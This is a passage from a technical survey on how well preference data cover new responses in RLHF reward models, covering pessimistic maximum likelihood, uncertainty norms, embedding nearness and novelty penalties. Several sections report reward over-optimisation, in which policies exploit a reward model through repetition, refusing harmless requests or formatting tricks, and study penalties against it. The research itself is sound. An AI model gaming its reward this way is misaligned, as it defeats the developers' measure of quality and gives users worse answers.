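The lemma could apply to text if many prefixes counted as the same state. Two solutions to a maths problem might reach x = 3 by different methods, and if only that value mattered from then on, a learner could treat them as one state. But annotators judge the whole response. They may mark it down because the second half repeats or contradicts the first, so the state would have to include everything in the first half that could affect their judgement of the second. A reward model compresses each text into a list of numbers, which gives some texts similar representations, but those texts may deserve different scores if the list omits a relevant difference between them.

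## Should coverage be judged in the reward model's feature space?

A reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called *features*. Its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to produce a score. Comparisons between responses are therefore evidence about the weights, which apply even to responses that nobody has compared. A new response has good *feature coverage* if the comparisons determine how the reward changes in the direction in which its features differ from those of known responses.

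Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out the theory for the simplest case. They assume that the true reward is

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d,

where φ(x, y) is the list of d features of response y to prompt x, and θ is the list of weights. They treat the features as known and fixed, for example because a developer takes them from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. That leaves only d unknown numbers, however many possible responses there are. The number of prompts doesn't matter either, because whatever the comparisons show about a weight on one prompt also applies to the others.

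### Which directions have the comparisons tested?

When an annotator chooses between y and y′, the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on θ · z, where z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). Each comparison therefore tests the weights along a single direction, z. Zhu and colleagues summarise the n comparisons in the *feature covariance*

Σ = the average of z zᵀ over the comparisons,

a d-by-d matrix that records how much the compared responses differ in each direction. How uncertain the reward is along a direction u then depends on the *uncertainty norm*

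U(u) = √( uᵀ (Σ + ρI)⁻¹ u ),

where I is the identity matrix. The small positive number ρ, called a ridge term, keeps U finite when no comparison has tested u.

Suppose a share p of the comparisons have the difference u, and the others have differences at right angles to u. Without the ridge term, U(u) is 1/√p, which is 1 if every comparison tests u and 10 if one in 100 does. Dividing n by U(u)² gives the number of comparisons that tested u. This number replaces N(a), the count of logged trials in the pessimist's penalty, except that a comparison can count as evidence about a response it didn't include.

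Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the first feature measures how much technical explanation a response contains, and the second how much plain explanation. Annotators compare only the technical response with the mixed one. If the true weights are 1 and 10, the technical response has a reward of 1 and the mixed one 5.5, and enough comparisons reveal this gap of 4.5. The features change by the same amounts from the mixed response to the plain one as from the technical response to the mixed one, so the reward must rise by another 4.5. The comparisons therefore determine the plain response's rank even though nobody has compared it.

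Song and colleagues use this example to explain how training can make an unseen best response more likely. The printed weights, 10 and 1, make the unseen response the worst of the three, so the explanation works only if the weights are swapped.

We now add a third feature, which is 1 if the response includes a computer program and 0 otherwise. The table shows the uncertainty of each response relative to the mixed one, with ρ = 0.01.

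| Response | Features | Compared? | Uncertainty norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | (1, 0, 0) | yes | 0.99 |
| Mixed | (½, ½, 0) | yes | 0 |
| Plain | (0, 1, 0) | no | 0.99 |
| Technical and plain, both in full | (1, 1, 0) | no | 7.1 |
| Mixed, with a program | (½, ½, 1) | no | 10 |

The plain response is as well covered as the technical one. The comparisons contain no information about the weight of the third feature, so the response with a program could be excellent or terrible, and its uncertainty is the highest possible for a feature difference of that length.

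The response that gives both explanations in full is a less obvious case. The comparisons show how much annotators value plain explanation relative to technical explanation, but not whether they would like more of both. Song and colleagues would count this response as covered because they calculate the covariance from the features themselves instead of from differences between compared responses. The features (1, 0) and (½, ½) point in different directions, which is enough to determine both weights if annotators give each response a numerical reward, but not if they only say which response is better.

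The uncertainty norm depends on direction as well as distance. A response with only a fragment of a program and the features (½, ½, 0.2) would be closer to the mixed response than the plain response is, but its uncertainty norm would be 2.

If every response has its own feature, this kind of extrapolation is not possible. Zhu and colleagues note that the data then determine the rewards only if a chain of comparisons links the responses. For example, if annotators have compared A with B and B with C, the data contain evidence about how A compares with C.

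### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Developers usually fit the weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights θ̂ that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

√( (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ (Σ + ρI) (θ̂ − θ) ) ≤ w, where w = constant × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (κ²n) + ρB² ).

Here B is the greatest length that θ can have. The factor κ accounts for the fact that when one response is far better than another, annotators almost always choose it, so their choices give little information about the exact size of the gap. With L as the greatest length of a feature list, κ is 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). (The printed lemma has LB in the exponents, but its proof gives 2LB.) 1/κ is about 9.5 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and about 405 if they lie between −3 and 3.

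The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂, which is narrow in the directions that many comparisons tested and long in the others. Along any direction u, the estimated reward is wrong by at most w × U(u). *Pessimistic maximum likelihood* gives each policy the lowest score that any weights in the ellipsoid allow:

score(π) = θ̂ · (φ̄(π) − v) − w × U(φ̄(π) − v),

where φ̄(π) is the average feature list of the policy's responses across prompts, and v is a fixed list of numbers called the *reference vector*. The learner picks the policy with the highest score. By the same argument as for lower confidence bounds on single actions, its loss against any comparison policy π* is at most

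2w × U(φ̄(π*) − v).

Only the comparison policy's uncertainty appears in the bound, so this is a single-policy guarantee. It is also a guarantee about averages over prompts, so the comparison policy's responses to particular prompts can be poorly covered if their untested differences cancel out.

The reference vector v is necessary because comparisons provide information only about differences between responses. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them tests only the second weight. With v = (0, 0) and ρ = 0.01, the first response has an uncertainty norm of about 10, nearly all of it from the first feature, which can't affect which response is better because both share it. With v = (1, 0), the norm falls to about 1. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature list in the data as v. For a language model, another natural choice is the average feature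 list of the reference policy's responses. Then φ̄(π*) − v is an average of differences between responses to the same prompt, the kind annotators judge.

The choice of v also affects which policy the pessimistic learner picks. The learner scores each policy by its advantage over v minus a penalty for uncertainty about that advantage, so it stays close to v when the data are poor.

### A best response that nobody compared

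Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which maximum likelihood fails and its pessimistic version succeeds. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 comparisons are between A and B, and one is between B and C. None includes D, the best response.

| Response | Features | True reward | Uncertainty norm, with C as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 31.6 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 31.6 |
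| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The true weight of the first feature is −1, and the only evidence about it is the single comparison of B with C. B wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit on θ allows, so A or B gets the highest score. The true reward of either is at least 1 lower than D's, so the expected loss is at least 0.27, however many more times A is compared with B. Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound of 0.1.

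Pessimism avoids this because the penalties on A and B don't shrink with more comparisons of A with B. Their uncertainty norm grows like √n, while w falls like 1/√n. D's uncertainty norm stays near 1, so its penalty does shrink. With few comparisons, the pessimistic learner may choose C, which is only 0.1 worse than D. With enough comparisons, it chooses D. This is possible because D differs from C in exactly the way that A differs from B.

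The dataset is deliberately lopsided. If comparisons like the one between B and C made up a fixed share of the data, however small, the maximum likelihood estimate would converge to the right weight as the dataset grew. The failure is relevant to datasets that grow by adding more comparisons of the same few kinds.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. They suggest substitutes, including the usual KL penalty for moving away from the original policy, and say their analysis gives a theoretical reason for that penalty. This seems to overstate what the analysis supports, because a KL penalty doesn't depend on Σ.

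### How many directions are there?

The width w contains √d, where d is the number of features, and the uncertainty norm usually contributes another √d. If the comparisons test every direction and there is no ridge term, the average of U(z)² over the dataset's own pairs is exactly d. With 4,096 features, a typical compared pair therefore has an uncertainty norm of about 64, even though an annotator has already judged that pair.

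Suppose the comparison policy differs from v by about as much as two compared responses differ. Then w × U is d/(κ√n), ignoring the constant and the log(1/δ) term. With rewards between −1 and 1 and the 40 million comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected, this is about 6, although no loss can exceed 2. Reducing w × U to 0.1 would take about 150 billion comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues prove that for some features, and with enough data, no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times U × √(d/n). Real features may be easier than this worst case. They suggest that the features of meaningful text usually lie on a low-dimensional surface, in which case pessimism would penalise responses that lie off it. If compared responses differed in only 50 directions, the figure of 6 would fall to about 0.08. However, the bound depends on the number of straight directions, and a curved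 surface can extend into many more of these than it has dimensions. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional but needs a plane to contain it.

Extra features can also make the learner too cautious. Suppose some features encode a response's language and all the comparisons are between English responses. A French response then differs from the English ones in a direction that the comparisons don't test, so a pessimistic learner lowers its score even if annotators would judge it by the same standards. The learner can't infer from the comparisons that the language features should have zero weight.

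### Rewards that are not linear

For a linear reward, the uncertainty norm has another interpretation that doesn't require features. Without the ridge term, U(u)² is the largest possible value of

(squared error along u) / (mean squared error on the compared pairs),

over all possible errors in the weights. A high value means that the weights could be badly wrong along u and still fit the comparisons well. The same ratio makes sense for any set of reward functions, including those that a neural network can represent. Theorists call conditions of this kind *generalised coverage*. Zhao and colleagues' D² is one example, and takes the worst case over single responses.

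Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, average over a policy's responses instead. They require a number C such that, for every function in the set,

mean squared error on the target policy's responses ≤ C × mean squared error on the data's responses.

They first subtract each function's average over the data's responses to a prompt. In their analysis of DPO and related methods, the functions are the log-probabilities of the policies that training could produce, but the same definition works for reward models.

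C never exceeds the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x), and it can be far smaller. In the earlier example, suppose that technical and mixed responses are equally common in the data and that the target policy always writes the plain response. The ratio is infinite because the plain response never appears in the data, but with linear rewards C is 9. The plain response is three times as far from the average of the data as the other two are, so the error on it can be three times as large, and the squared error nine times as large.

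The answer depends on the set of functions. Suppose the set allows the reward to curve as responses become less technical, perhaps because readers like some plain language but not too much. A curve through the technical and mixed responses can have any height at the plain one, so C becomes infinite. If the set contains only the true reward function, coverage of every response is perfect. A network flexible enough to fit any set of scores gives no better guarantee than a separate reward for every response. For C to be useful, the set must contain only the functions that training is likely to find, and nobody has a good description of those for a large reward model.

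Zhu and colleagues also extend their analysis to nonlinear rewards by replacing the features with gradients, which record how the reward would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly. These gradients come from the true reward function, so a developer can't calculate them. The resulting error bound also has a term that doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate, because the gradients describe the network only approximately. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the gradients and the parameters have length at most 1, and the gradients change slowly, at a rate of at most 0.1. The bound on the parameter error still never falls below about 1, before multiplying by its constant. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether anyone can remove this term.

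*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) returns to linear features and compares how widely two policies' features spread. Its C is the smallest number for which the target policy's features vary at most C times as much as the data's in every direction. Each policy's variation is measured around its own average. If the two policies' weights differ by a distance r, C is at most e^(2r), which is about 485 million for r = 10. C may be much smaller than this bound, and can grow as slowly as a power of r.

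Feature coverage helps only when responses share features. Kim and colleagues prove that offline learning can be slow by constructing a problem in which each response has its own feature. In this problem, C grows exponentially with the size of the region where the best weights might lie. Their result applies to any method that learns only from comparisons of the initial policy's responses. Once there are enough comparisons for C/n to be below 1/d², the worst-case KL divergence between the best policy and the learned one is at least of order C/n.

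Coverage can also improve during training if annotators compare the latest policy's responses, because each policy tends to cover the target better than the one before. Suppose C is 1 million, the distance to the best weights is at most 10, and the permitted error in the weights is 0.1. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, a fixed dataset would need about 100 million comparisons, while repeated rounds would need about 5 million in total. This saving, like the one Zhao and colleagues found, depends on new labels.

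### Features that change during training

Freezing the features simplifies the mathematics, but developers usually train the whole reward model. Zhu and colleagues give InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, as an example. The width w then understates the uncertainty, because it accounts only for errors in the d weights. Training also fits the features to the annotators' choices by adjusting what may be billions of other parameters.

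*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small network that has to find the right feature. A list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution stands in for a prompt and response. The true reward depends only on the list's position along one hidden direction, a setup called a *single-index model*. The network is trained on noisy numerical rewards, not comparisons.

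In the first stage, training adjusts the direction each neuron responds to. It weights each example by exp(reward/β), similar to the factor by which preference training multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so high-reward examples count for more. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of the neurons align with the hidden direction if β exceeds a threshold that doesn't depend on d. They suggest that with a smaller β, a few misleading high-reward examples could dominate before the network has found the feature. Their bound on the number of examples grows at least in proportion to d.

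The second stage freezes the neurons' directions and fits only the last layer, using new examples. The first stage did not use these examples, so the features do not depend on them, as the linear theory requires. A developer could do the same by fitting the features on some of the comparisons and the final weights on the rest.

Coverage still matters after the network has found the right feature. The bound on the policy's loss includes a factor for how well the weighted training examples cover the policies between the target policy and the learned one. The bound also depends on how strongly the policy is then optimized for reward, which a second β controls just as λ controls the KL penalty. The table shows how much the two learning terms in the bound grow when this β is halved, excluding the coverage factor. In the first two rows, an imperfect earlier reward model supplies the weights on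 the examples, and the number of directions is how many the neurons and the true reward span together.

| Source of the weights | Error from imperfect features | Error from limited data |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reward model, 2 directions | × 4 | × 2.8 |
| Earlier reward model, 20 directions | × 2,048 | × 64 |
| Observed rewards, any number of directions | at most × 3.4 | at most × 2.6 |

These are upper limits, and Higuchi and colleagues note that knowing more about the earlier reward model's peaks can reduce the dependence on the number of directions. Still, the contrast suggests that a large number of directions is most harmful when an imperfect reward model is used to determine which examples matter.

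The result shows that a network can learn the right feature under favourable conditions. One condition is that the inputs are normally distributed and vary equally in every direction, so the examples always contain evidence about the direction that matters. Preference data may lack such evidence: if no compared response contains a program, the reward model can't learn from the comparisons how much annotators care about programs.

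### What the features leave out

All these guarantees assume that the true reward is a function of the features, or at least belongs to the set of functions that the learner considers. Suppose a reward model has no feature for whether a response includes a program. The mixed response then has the features (½, ½) with or without a program, so the uncertainty norm of the version with a program relative to the version without one falls from 10 to 0. If the program deletes the user's files, the true reward may be −50, but the reward model gives the response 5.5 and pessimism subtracts nothing extra for the program.

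More comparisons of technical and mixed responses make this worse. They reduce w, so the calculated limit on the error shrinks while the actual error stays the same.

Removing a feature never raises the uncertainty norm, and removing functions from the set never raises the largest ratio in generalised coverage. A reward model that gave every response the same features would have perfect coverage by these measures but would be useless. A low uncertainty norm is therefore reassuring only if there is separate reason to think the features include everything annotators care about.

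Kim and colleagues say their results can accommodate a target outside the set by adding an error term. This is useful if the term is small on the new policy's responses. In the example, the missing feature causes no error on the compared responses but an error of more than 50 on the new one, so the comparisons cannot be used to estimate how large the term should be.

How often reward models discard something important is an empirical question. Fitting the comparisons doesn't require a reward model to preserve a distinction that never separates the compared responses. But a pre-trained model already represents many distinctions, and brief training may leave most of them intact. Higuchi and colleagues' analysis can't answer the question, because the true reward in their model depends on a single direction, so ignoring all the others does no harm.

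A developer could calculate the uncertainty norm from the pre-trained model's features, before training on the comparisons changes them. This would probably preserve more distinctions, but there would be more directions to test. The norm would flag a response that includes a program if the pre-trained model represents the program's presence. It wouldn't flag a harmful program among harmless ones unless the model also represents the difference between them.

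## Can nearness in an embedding space stand in for coverage?

An *embedding* represents a text as a list of numbers, which gives its position as a point in space. Under *embedding coverage*, a new response counts as covered if its point lies close to the points of the responses in the data. A reward model may use the same numbers as features, but feature coverage is a different test. It depends on whether the comparisons determine the reward in the direction of the new response, however far that response is from the data.

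The two tests give opposite rankings in the earlier example of technical and plain explanations. The plain response is at a distance of 0.71 from the nearest compared response, and the mixed response, which includes a fragment of a program, is only 0.2 away. The mixed response is therefore better covered by nearness, but its uncertainty norm is twice that of the plain response because no comparison tested the effect of adding a program.

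Nearness is still attractive because it doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of features. Some evidence from images also supports it, since Bonnasse-Gahot's classifiers made more mistakes on images far from their training data.

### How quickly can the reward change?

Being near a known response is informative only if similar embeddings have similar rewards. The usual way to state this is the *smoothness assumption*:

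|r(x, y) − r(x, y′)| ≤ L × (distance between the embeddings of y and y′),

where L is a fixed number. If the data determine the reward of y to within ε, they determine the reward of anything at distance h to within ε + Lh. A pessimistic learner can therefore subtract ε + Lh from the known response's estimated reward. With L = 2, for example, a response at distance 0.1 is at most 0.2 better or worse than its neighbour.

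To get that guarantee everywhere, the data must include a point within 0.1 of every possible response. Suppose the embeddings fill a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A ball of radius h has h^d times the volume, so covering the larger ball takes at least (1/h)^d points. The last column of the table applies this formula to 80 million points, the most responses that Liu and colleagues' 40 million comparisons could contain.

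| Dimensions | Fewest points needed for h = 0.1 | Smallest h possible with 80 million points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 8 | 100 million | 0.10 |
| 64 | 10^64 | 0.75 |
| 4,096 | 10^4096 | 0.996 |

In 4,096 dimensions, 80 million points cover the unit ball hardly better than a single point at its centre, which is within a distance of 1 of every point in the ball.

Covering real embeddings probably takes fewer points, because they don't fill the space. If they lie on a curved surface, the number of points needed depends on the dimension of the surface. About 32 points are enough to come within 0.1 of every point on a circle of radius 1, even if the circle sits in a space with thousands of dimensions. Linear features lack this advantage, because they require data in every straight direction that the surface extends into. The data also need to cover only the responses that the policy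 will write.

The size of L also matters, and nobody can determine it from the data. If two compared responses are close together and have very different rewards, L must be large. But a dataset without such a pair doesn't show that L is small, because the reward may change most steeply between responses that nobody compared.

### Small edits and long moves

Small edits such as adding "not" can make the true reward change steeply. Suppose adding "not" to medical advice moves the embedding by 0.05 and changes the reward by 10. The Lipschitz constant L must then be at least 200, and keeping the error to 0.2 requires a neighbour within 0.001. Even in eight dimensions, covering the space that closely takes at least 10^24 points. A wrong digit causes the same difficulty, because a dose of 70 milligrams instead of 10 differs by one character and could be fatal.

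Translation causes the opposite problem, since it can move an answer's embedding far without changing the answer's quality. The smoothness assumption still holds, because it allows distant responses to have equal rewards, but the resulting guarantee is useless. If the translation is at distance 1 and L is 200, the guarantee only places its reward within 200 of the original's, and a pessimistic learner would reject it.

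The distances in these examples are invented, and real ones depend on the embedding. An embedding trained to predict preferences may separate safe from dangerous advice better than one trained to predict the next word. But if a reward model gives a sentence and its negation almost the same features, it also gives them almost the same score. Distance measured in those features can't reveal the mistake, because the two sentences are also close together there.

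### What if the embedding leaves something out?

An older line of work on recommendation and other logged decisions replaces coverage of actions with coverage of embeddings, and shows what this costs. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would perform by using a log of another policy's choices. The standard estimator, inverse propensity scoring, takes the average of

π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) × reward

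over the log, where π₀ is the policy that made the logged choices. This needs *common support*, meaning that π₀ sometimes takes every action that π might take. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, point out that this is hard to achieve when there are many actions, and that the estimator is biased without it. Even with common support, as *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) notes, rarely logged actions get large weights, which make the estimate erratic.

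Saito and Joachims replace the probability of an action with the probability of its embedding. They then need only *common embedding support*, which means that every embedding the new policy might produce must have some chance of appearing under the old one. An action can be missing from the log as long as another action with the same embedding is there. For the estimate to be unbiased, the embedding must also capture everything about the action that affects the reward.

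For example, suppose the embedding of a customer-service reply records only whether it offers a refund. The old policy offered a refund in 20% of its replies. Those replies had an average reward of 0.9, and the rest averaged 0.5. A new policy words all its replies differently and offers a refund 70% of the time. Both embeddings have common support even though none of the replies do. The new policy's estimated value is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

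Now suppose the new policy's refund offers state the wrong amount, so their true average reward is 0.4. The policy's true value is 0.43, but the estimate stays at 0.78. A larger log doesn't help, because the embedding doesn't record the amount.

Adding the amount to the embedding would remove this bias, but it would divide the log into smaller groups. If the embedding recorded every word, the method would reduce to inverse propensity scoring, with no common support. Saito and Joachims therefore recommend dropping the less relevant parts of an embedding, accepting some bias to reduce the total error. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* mentions a related method that clusters similar actions and uses the probability of the cluster.

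Text embeddings are usually lists of continuous values, so two different responses rarely have exactly the same embedding. Applying this idea to text therefore requires treating nearby embeddings as if they were the same, which again relies on the smoothness assumption.

### Prediction error as a sign of novelty

Measuring the distance to every stored response is slow, and in a space with many dimensions even the nearest one may be far away. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead train a network on familiar responses and treat its errors on a new response as a sign that the response is unfamiliar.

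The idea comes from online reinforcement learning, where a system benefits from exploring new situations. In *random network distillation*, one network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to predict the first network's outputs in situations the system has visited. The prediction error is usually small in familiar situations and large in new ones, so the system receives a bonus where the error is large. *Caution* instead applies a penalty where the error is large.

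The method applies to best-of-N sampling. Its target T(x, y) is the reward model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network, after the first ten layers. A predictor P, usually with a simpler design, learns to reproduce that list. It trains on responses that the language model itself wrote, and needs no labels. The method then picks the response with the highest value of

reward-model score − λ × ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

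Yu and colleagues tested this with the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor on at most 5,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside maths. N ranged from 1 to 512. Each entry below shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

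| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Prediction error | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, drawing more samples eventually made the answers much worse. Caution prevented most of this decline on GSM8K, and its final accuracy was 9.6 points higher than the reward model's. Accuracy with caution still fell 1.5 points from its peak, although Yu and colleagues describe the improvement with N as monotonic. Their headline relative gain of 15.5% compares caution's best result with the reward model's final one. When both are measured at N = 512, the relative gain is 13.4%.

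On the two unfamiliar datasets, prediction error alone (the middle row) beat both the reward model and the combination. This is surprising because a pure measure of coverage contains no information about whether a response is good. Yu and colleagues attribute the result to the reward model being unreliable on harder problems. That explains why the reward model does badly, but it doesn't fully explain why the familiar responses are more often correct.

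Formatting may explain part of the gain. The prompts ask for the final number after a special marker, but the reward model often favours long explanations that leave it out. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. In another, caution moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems, most responses contain the right answer but some break the format, and that the prediction error filters these out. A simple rule that discards badly formatted answers might achieve some of the same gain. Comparing the two would show how much of caution's success comes from detecting uncertain rewards.

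Other tests show that the choice of representation matters. The best final accuracy on GSM8K was 74.9% when a random network supplied the target, as in the original method, and 81.0% when the reward model's hidden states were used instead. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the target must capture something meaningful about the text.

More accurate predictors were not better at detecting novelty. Predictors with the reward model's architecture had about half the training error of simpler ones, but their final accuracies were lower, at 78.4% and 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the stronger predictors also learned to reproduce the hidden states of unfamiliar responses. In the extreme case, a predictor that copied the reward model's first ten layers exactly would make no errors, so every response would look familiar. Prediction error therefore depends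 on what a particular predictor fails to learn, and is not a distance in the usual sense.

### What the theory of caution assumes

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution works in a simplified setting. Each response is a point drawn from a normal distribution. The true reward is a weighted sum that depends only on a few directions, which together form a subspace V. The reward model has the right weights within V and wrong ones outside it. Best-of-N then obtains this share of the best available reward:

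1 / √(1 + s²),

where s is the spread of the reward model's errors divided by the spread of the true rewards. If the two spreads are equal, the share is 71% for every N.

A predictor trained only on points in V learns nothing about the other directions, so its error grows with a point's distance from V. Subtracting this error limits the shortfall from the best available reward to an amount that doesn't depend on N. The best available reward grows roughly as √(2 log N), so the fraction of it obtained this way approaches 100% as N increases.

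In the proof, the predictor's training data lie inside V and the language model's responses do not, whereas in the experiments the predictor trains on the responses themselves. If it did so in the linear version of the proof, it would learn every direction in which the responses vary, including those where the reward model is wrong, and the penalty would disappear.

The setting also doesn't reproduce the problem that caution is meant to solve. Best-of-N gets a fixed share of a growing reward there, so its true reward keeps rising with N, whereas in the experiments it fell.

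Finally, the proof's condition is closer to feature coverage than to nearness. The penalty is zero anywhere in V, even far from the training data, because the predictor has learned the right weights for every direction in V, though real networks may not extrapolate this well.

### Distance in a compressed space

Another way to detect unusual responses is to measure how far they are from the centre of a model's ordinary ones. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this in a space they design for the purpose.

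They begin with a reward model called InfoRM, which has an *information bottleneck*. It converts each prompt and response into a normal distribution over a short list of numbers, typically 64 to 256 of them. It then draws a point from that distribution and calculates the reward from the point. Training maximises

log-probability of the annotators' choices − β × KL(the text's distribution ‖ a standard normal distribution).

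The second term penalizes the model for preserving information about a text. The model therefore tends to keep what helps it predict preferences and discard the rest, such as irrelevant differences in length.

Next, Miao and colleagues collect responses from the starting model, before reinforcement learning, and calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of their points. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new point s is

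D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ).

Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a point is relative to the spread of the data. Suppose the points have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the two vary independently. A point 5 units from the mean in the first direction has a Mahalanobis distance of only 0.5. A point 1 unit from the mean in the second direction has a distance of 10, although it is closer to the mean in ordinary distance. During reinforcement learning, the method subtracts γD from the reward-model score.

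To check whether D is a useful warning, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify responses that showed signs of exploiting the reward model (severe repetition, refusing harmless requests, and drifting off the subject). Across four language models and 15 datasets, the flagged responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the others. The two groups overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance, and cosine distance, which compares only directions, was near zero for both. Outliers in the space of a standard reward model were not a reliable sign of these failures.

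A warning signal can therefore depend on both the representation and the distance formula. The result also covers only fairly obvious failures. GPT-4 wasn't instructed to look for factual errors, so the experiment doesn't show that a wrong dose or a missing "not" would be detected.

The next table compares policies trained with the same InfoRM reward model but different penalties, as judged by GPT-4. Each entry gives the percentages of wins and losses for the Mahalanobis penalty, and the rest are ties. The helpful and harmless prompts come from two datasets published by Anthropic.

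| Starting model | Against KL penalty, helpful | Against KL penalty, harmless | Against no penalty, helpful | Against no penalty, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.0 to 13.0 | 30.0 to 24.2 | 28.2 to 24.2 | 39.2 to 16.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.4 to 16.8 | 32.0 to 26.0 | 25.8 to 20.8 | 43.6 to 17.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.7 to 15.9 | 33.3 to 27.2 | 31.5 to 19.4 | 42.0 to 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.2 to 17.0 | 31.6 to 27.5 | 31.5 to 28.1 | 34.8 to 19.6 |

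In every comparison, the Mahalanobis penalty won more often than it lost. On helpful prompts, it easily beat the KL penalty but was only slightly better than no penalty, so most of its advantage over the KL penalty there seems to come from avoiding that penalty's restrictions. On harmless prompts, where overoptimisation was worse, it was clearly better than no penalty, but the KL penalty was almost as good.

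Miao and colleagues also use the distance to monitor training. If the starting model's points follow a normal distribution in 64 dimensions, a typical point has a Mahalanobis distance of about 8, and only 1% exceed 9.7. A sudden increase in the share of responses beyond such a threshold is a sign to stop training.

A point near the mean may not be near any data. A typical sample is 8 units from the mean, so the penalty still favours moving towards a centre where there are hardly any samples. If the starting model's responses formed two separate clusters, such as answers and refusals, the mean might lie in an empty region between them. A strange half-refusal there would be very close to the mean. The bottleneck reduces this risk by encouraging the points to form a single cloud, but doesn't rule it out.

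The bottleneck also favors discarding any feature on which the compared responses never differ, such as whether a response includes a program. A response with a harmful program may then be embedded close to ordinary responses.

### When is Mahalanobis distance a form of pessimism?

Miao and colleagues argue that their penalty is equivalent to pessimism. Their derivation assumes that:

- the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features from InfoRM;
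- the true weights lie within a certain ellipsoid around the fitted ones;
- every compared response is an independent draw from the starting model;
- the features have an average of zero.

If h and h′ are the features of two independent responses from the starting model, and both average zero, then the average of (h − h′)(h − h′)ᵀ is twice the average of hhᵀ. The covariance of the comparisons is therefore twice the covariance of the responses. This makes the Mahalanobis distance proportional to the uncertainty norm, so the farther a response is from the mean, the more uncertain its reward remains after the comparisons.

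The third assumption is doubtful even in their experiments. They trained the starting models on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, while the comparisons came from Anthropic's datasets. The two responses in a comparison also answer the same prompt, so their features are unlikely to be independent. If a feature has a correlation of 0.9 between such responses, perhaps because it mostly reflects the topic, the variance of the difference between its two values is only a tenth of what the derivation assumes. The Mahalanobis distance then understates the uncertainty in that direction by a factor of about 3.

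In their derivation, Miao and colleagues also find the worst possible weights separately for each response, while Zhu and colleagues find one set of weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. Miao and colleagues treat the two approaches as equivalent, but choosing weights separately generally gives a lower score. This makes their method more cautious, which may be acceptable.

Another difference is that developers tune γ. If γ is fixed, the Mahalanobis penalty, like the KL penalty, stays the same no matter how many comparisons annotators make.

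### Near the model or near the comparisons?

Both methods measure how far a response is from what a language model usually writes, not how far it is from the responses that annotators compared. Yu and colleagues describe the language model's samples as a convenient substitute for the reward model's training data. But their reward model dates from 2023, so its training data can't contain responses from Llama 3.2, which didn't exist yet.

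Like BSPO's test, either method can therefore pass a fluent Welsh answer when annotators have compared only English ones. Conversely, if the comparisons include many excellent answers from a stronger model, a policy that learns to write similar answers is penalized for moving away from its own earlier samples, even though annotators have judged that kind of response most often.

A developer who has the comparisons could reduce both errors by training the predictor on the compared responses, or by calculating μ and Σ from them. Yu and colleagues suggest the smaller step of generating the samples from the reward model's training prompts. They call this the gold standard, although the language model would still write the responses.

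Even distance from the compared responses would not account for how many times annotators compared them or whether the labels were correct. A new response may be close to one that annotators compared only once and labeled incorrectly, or equally close to one they compared a thousand times, but the evidence about the reward would differ.

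## What do experiments show about reward models on unfamiliar text?

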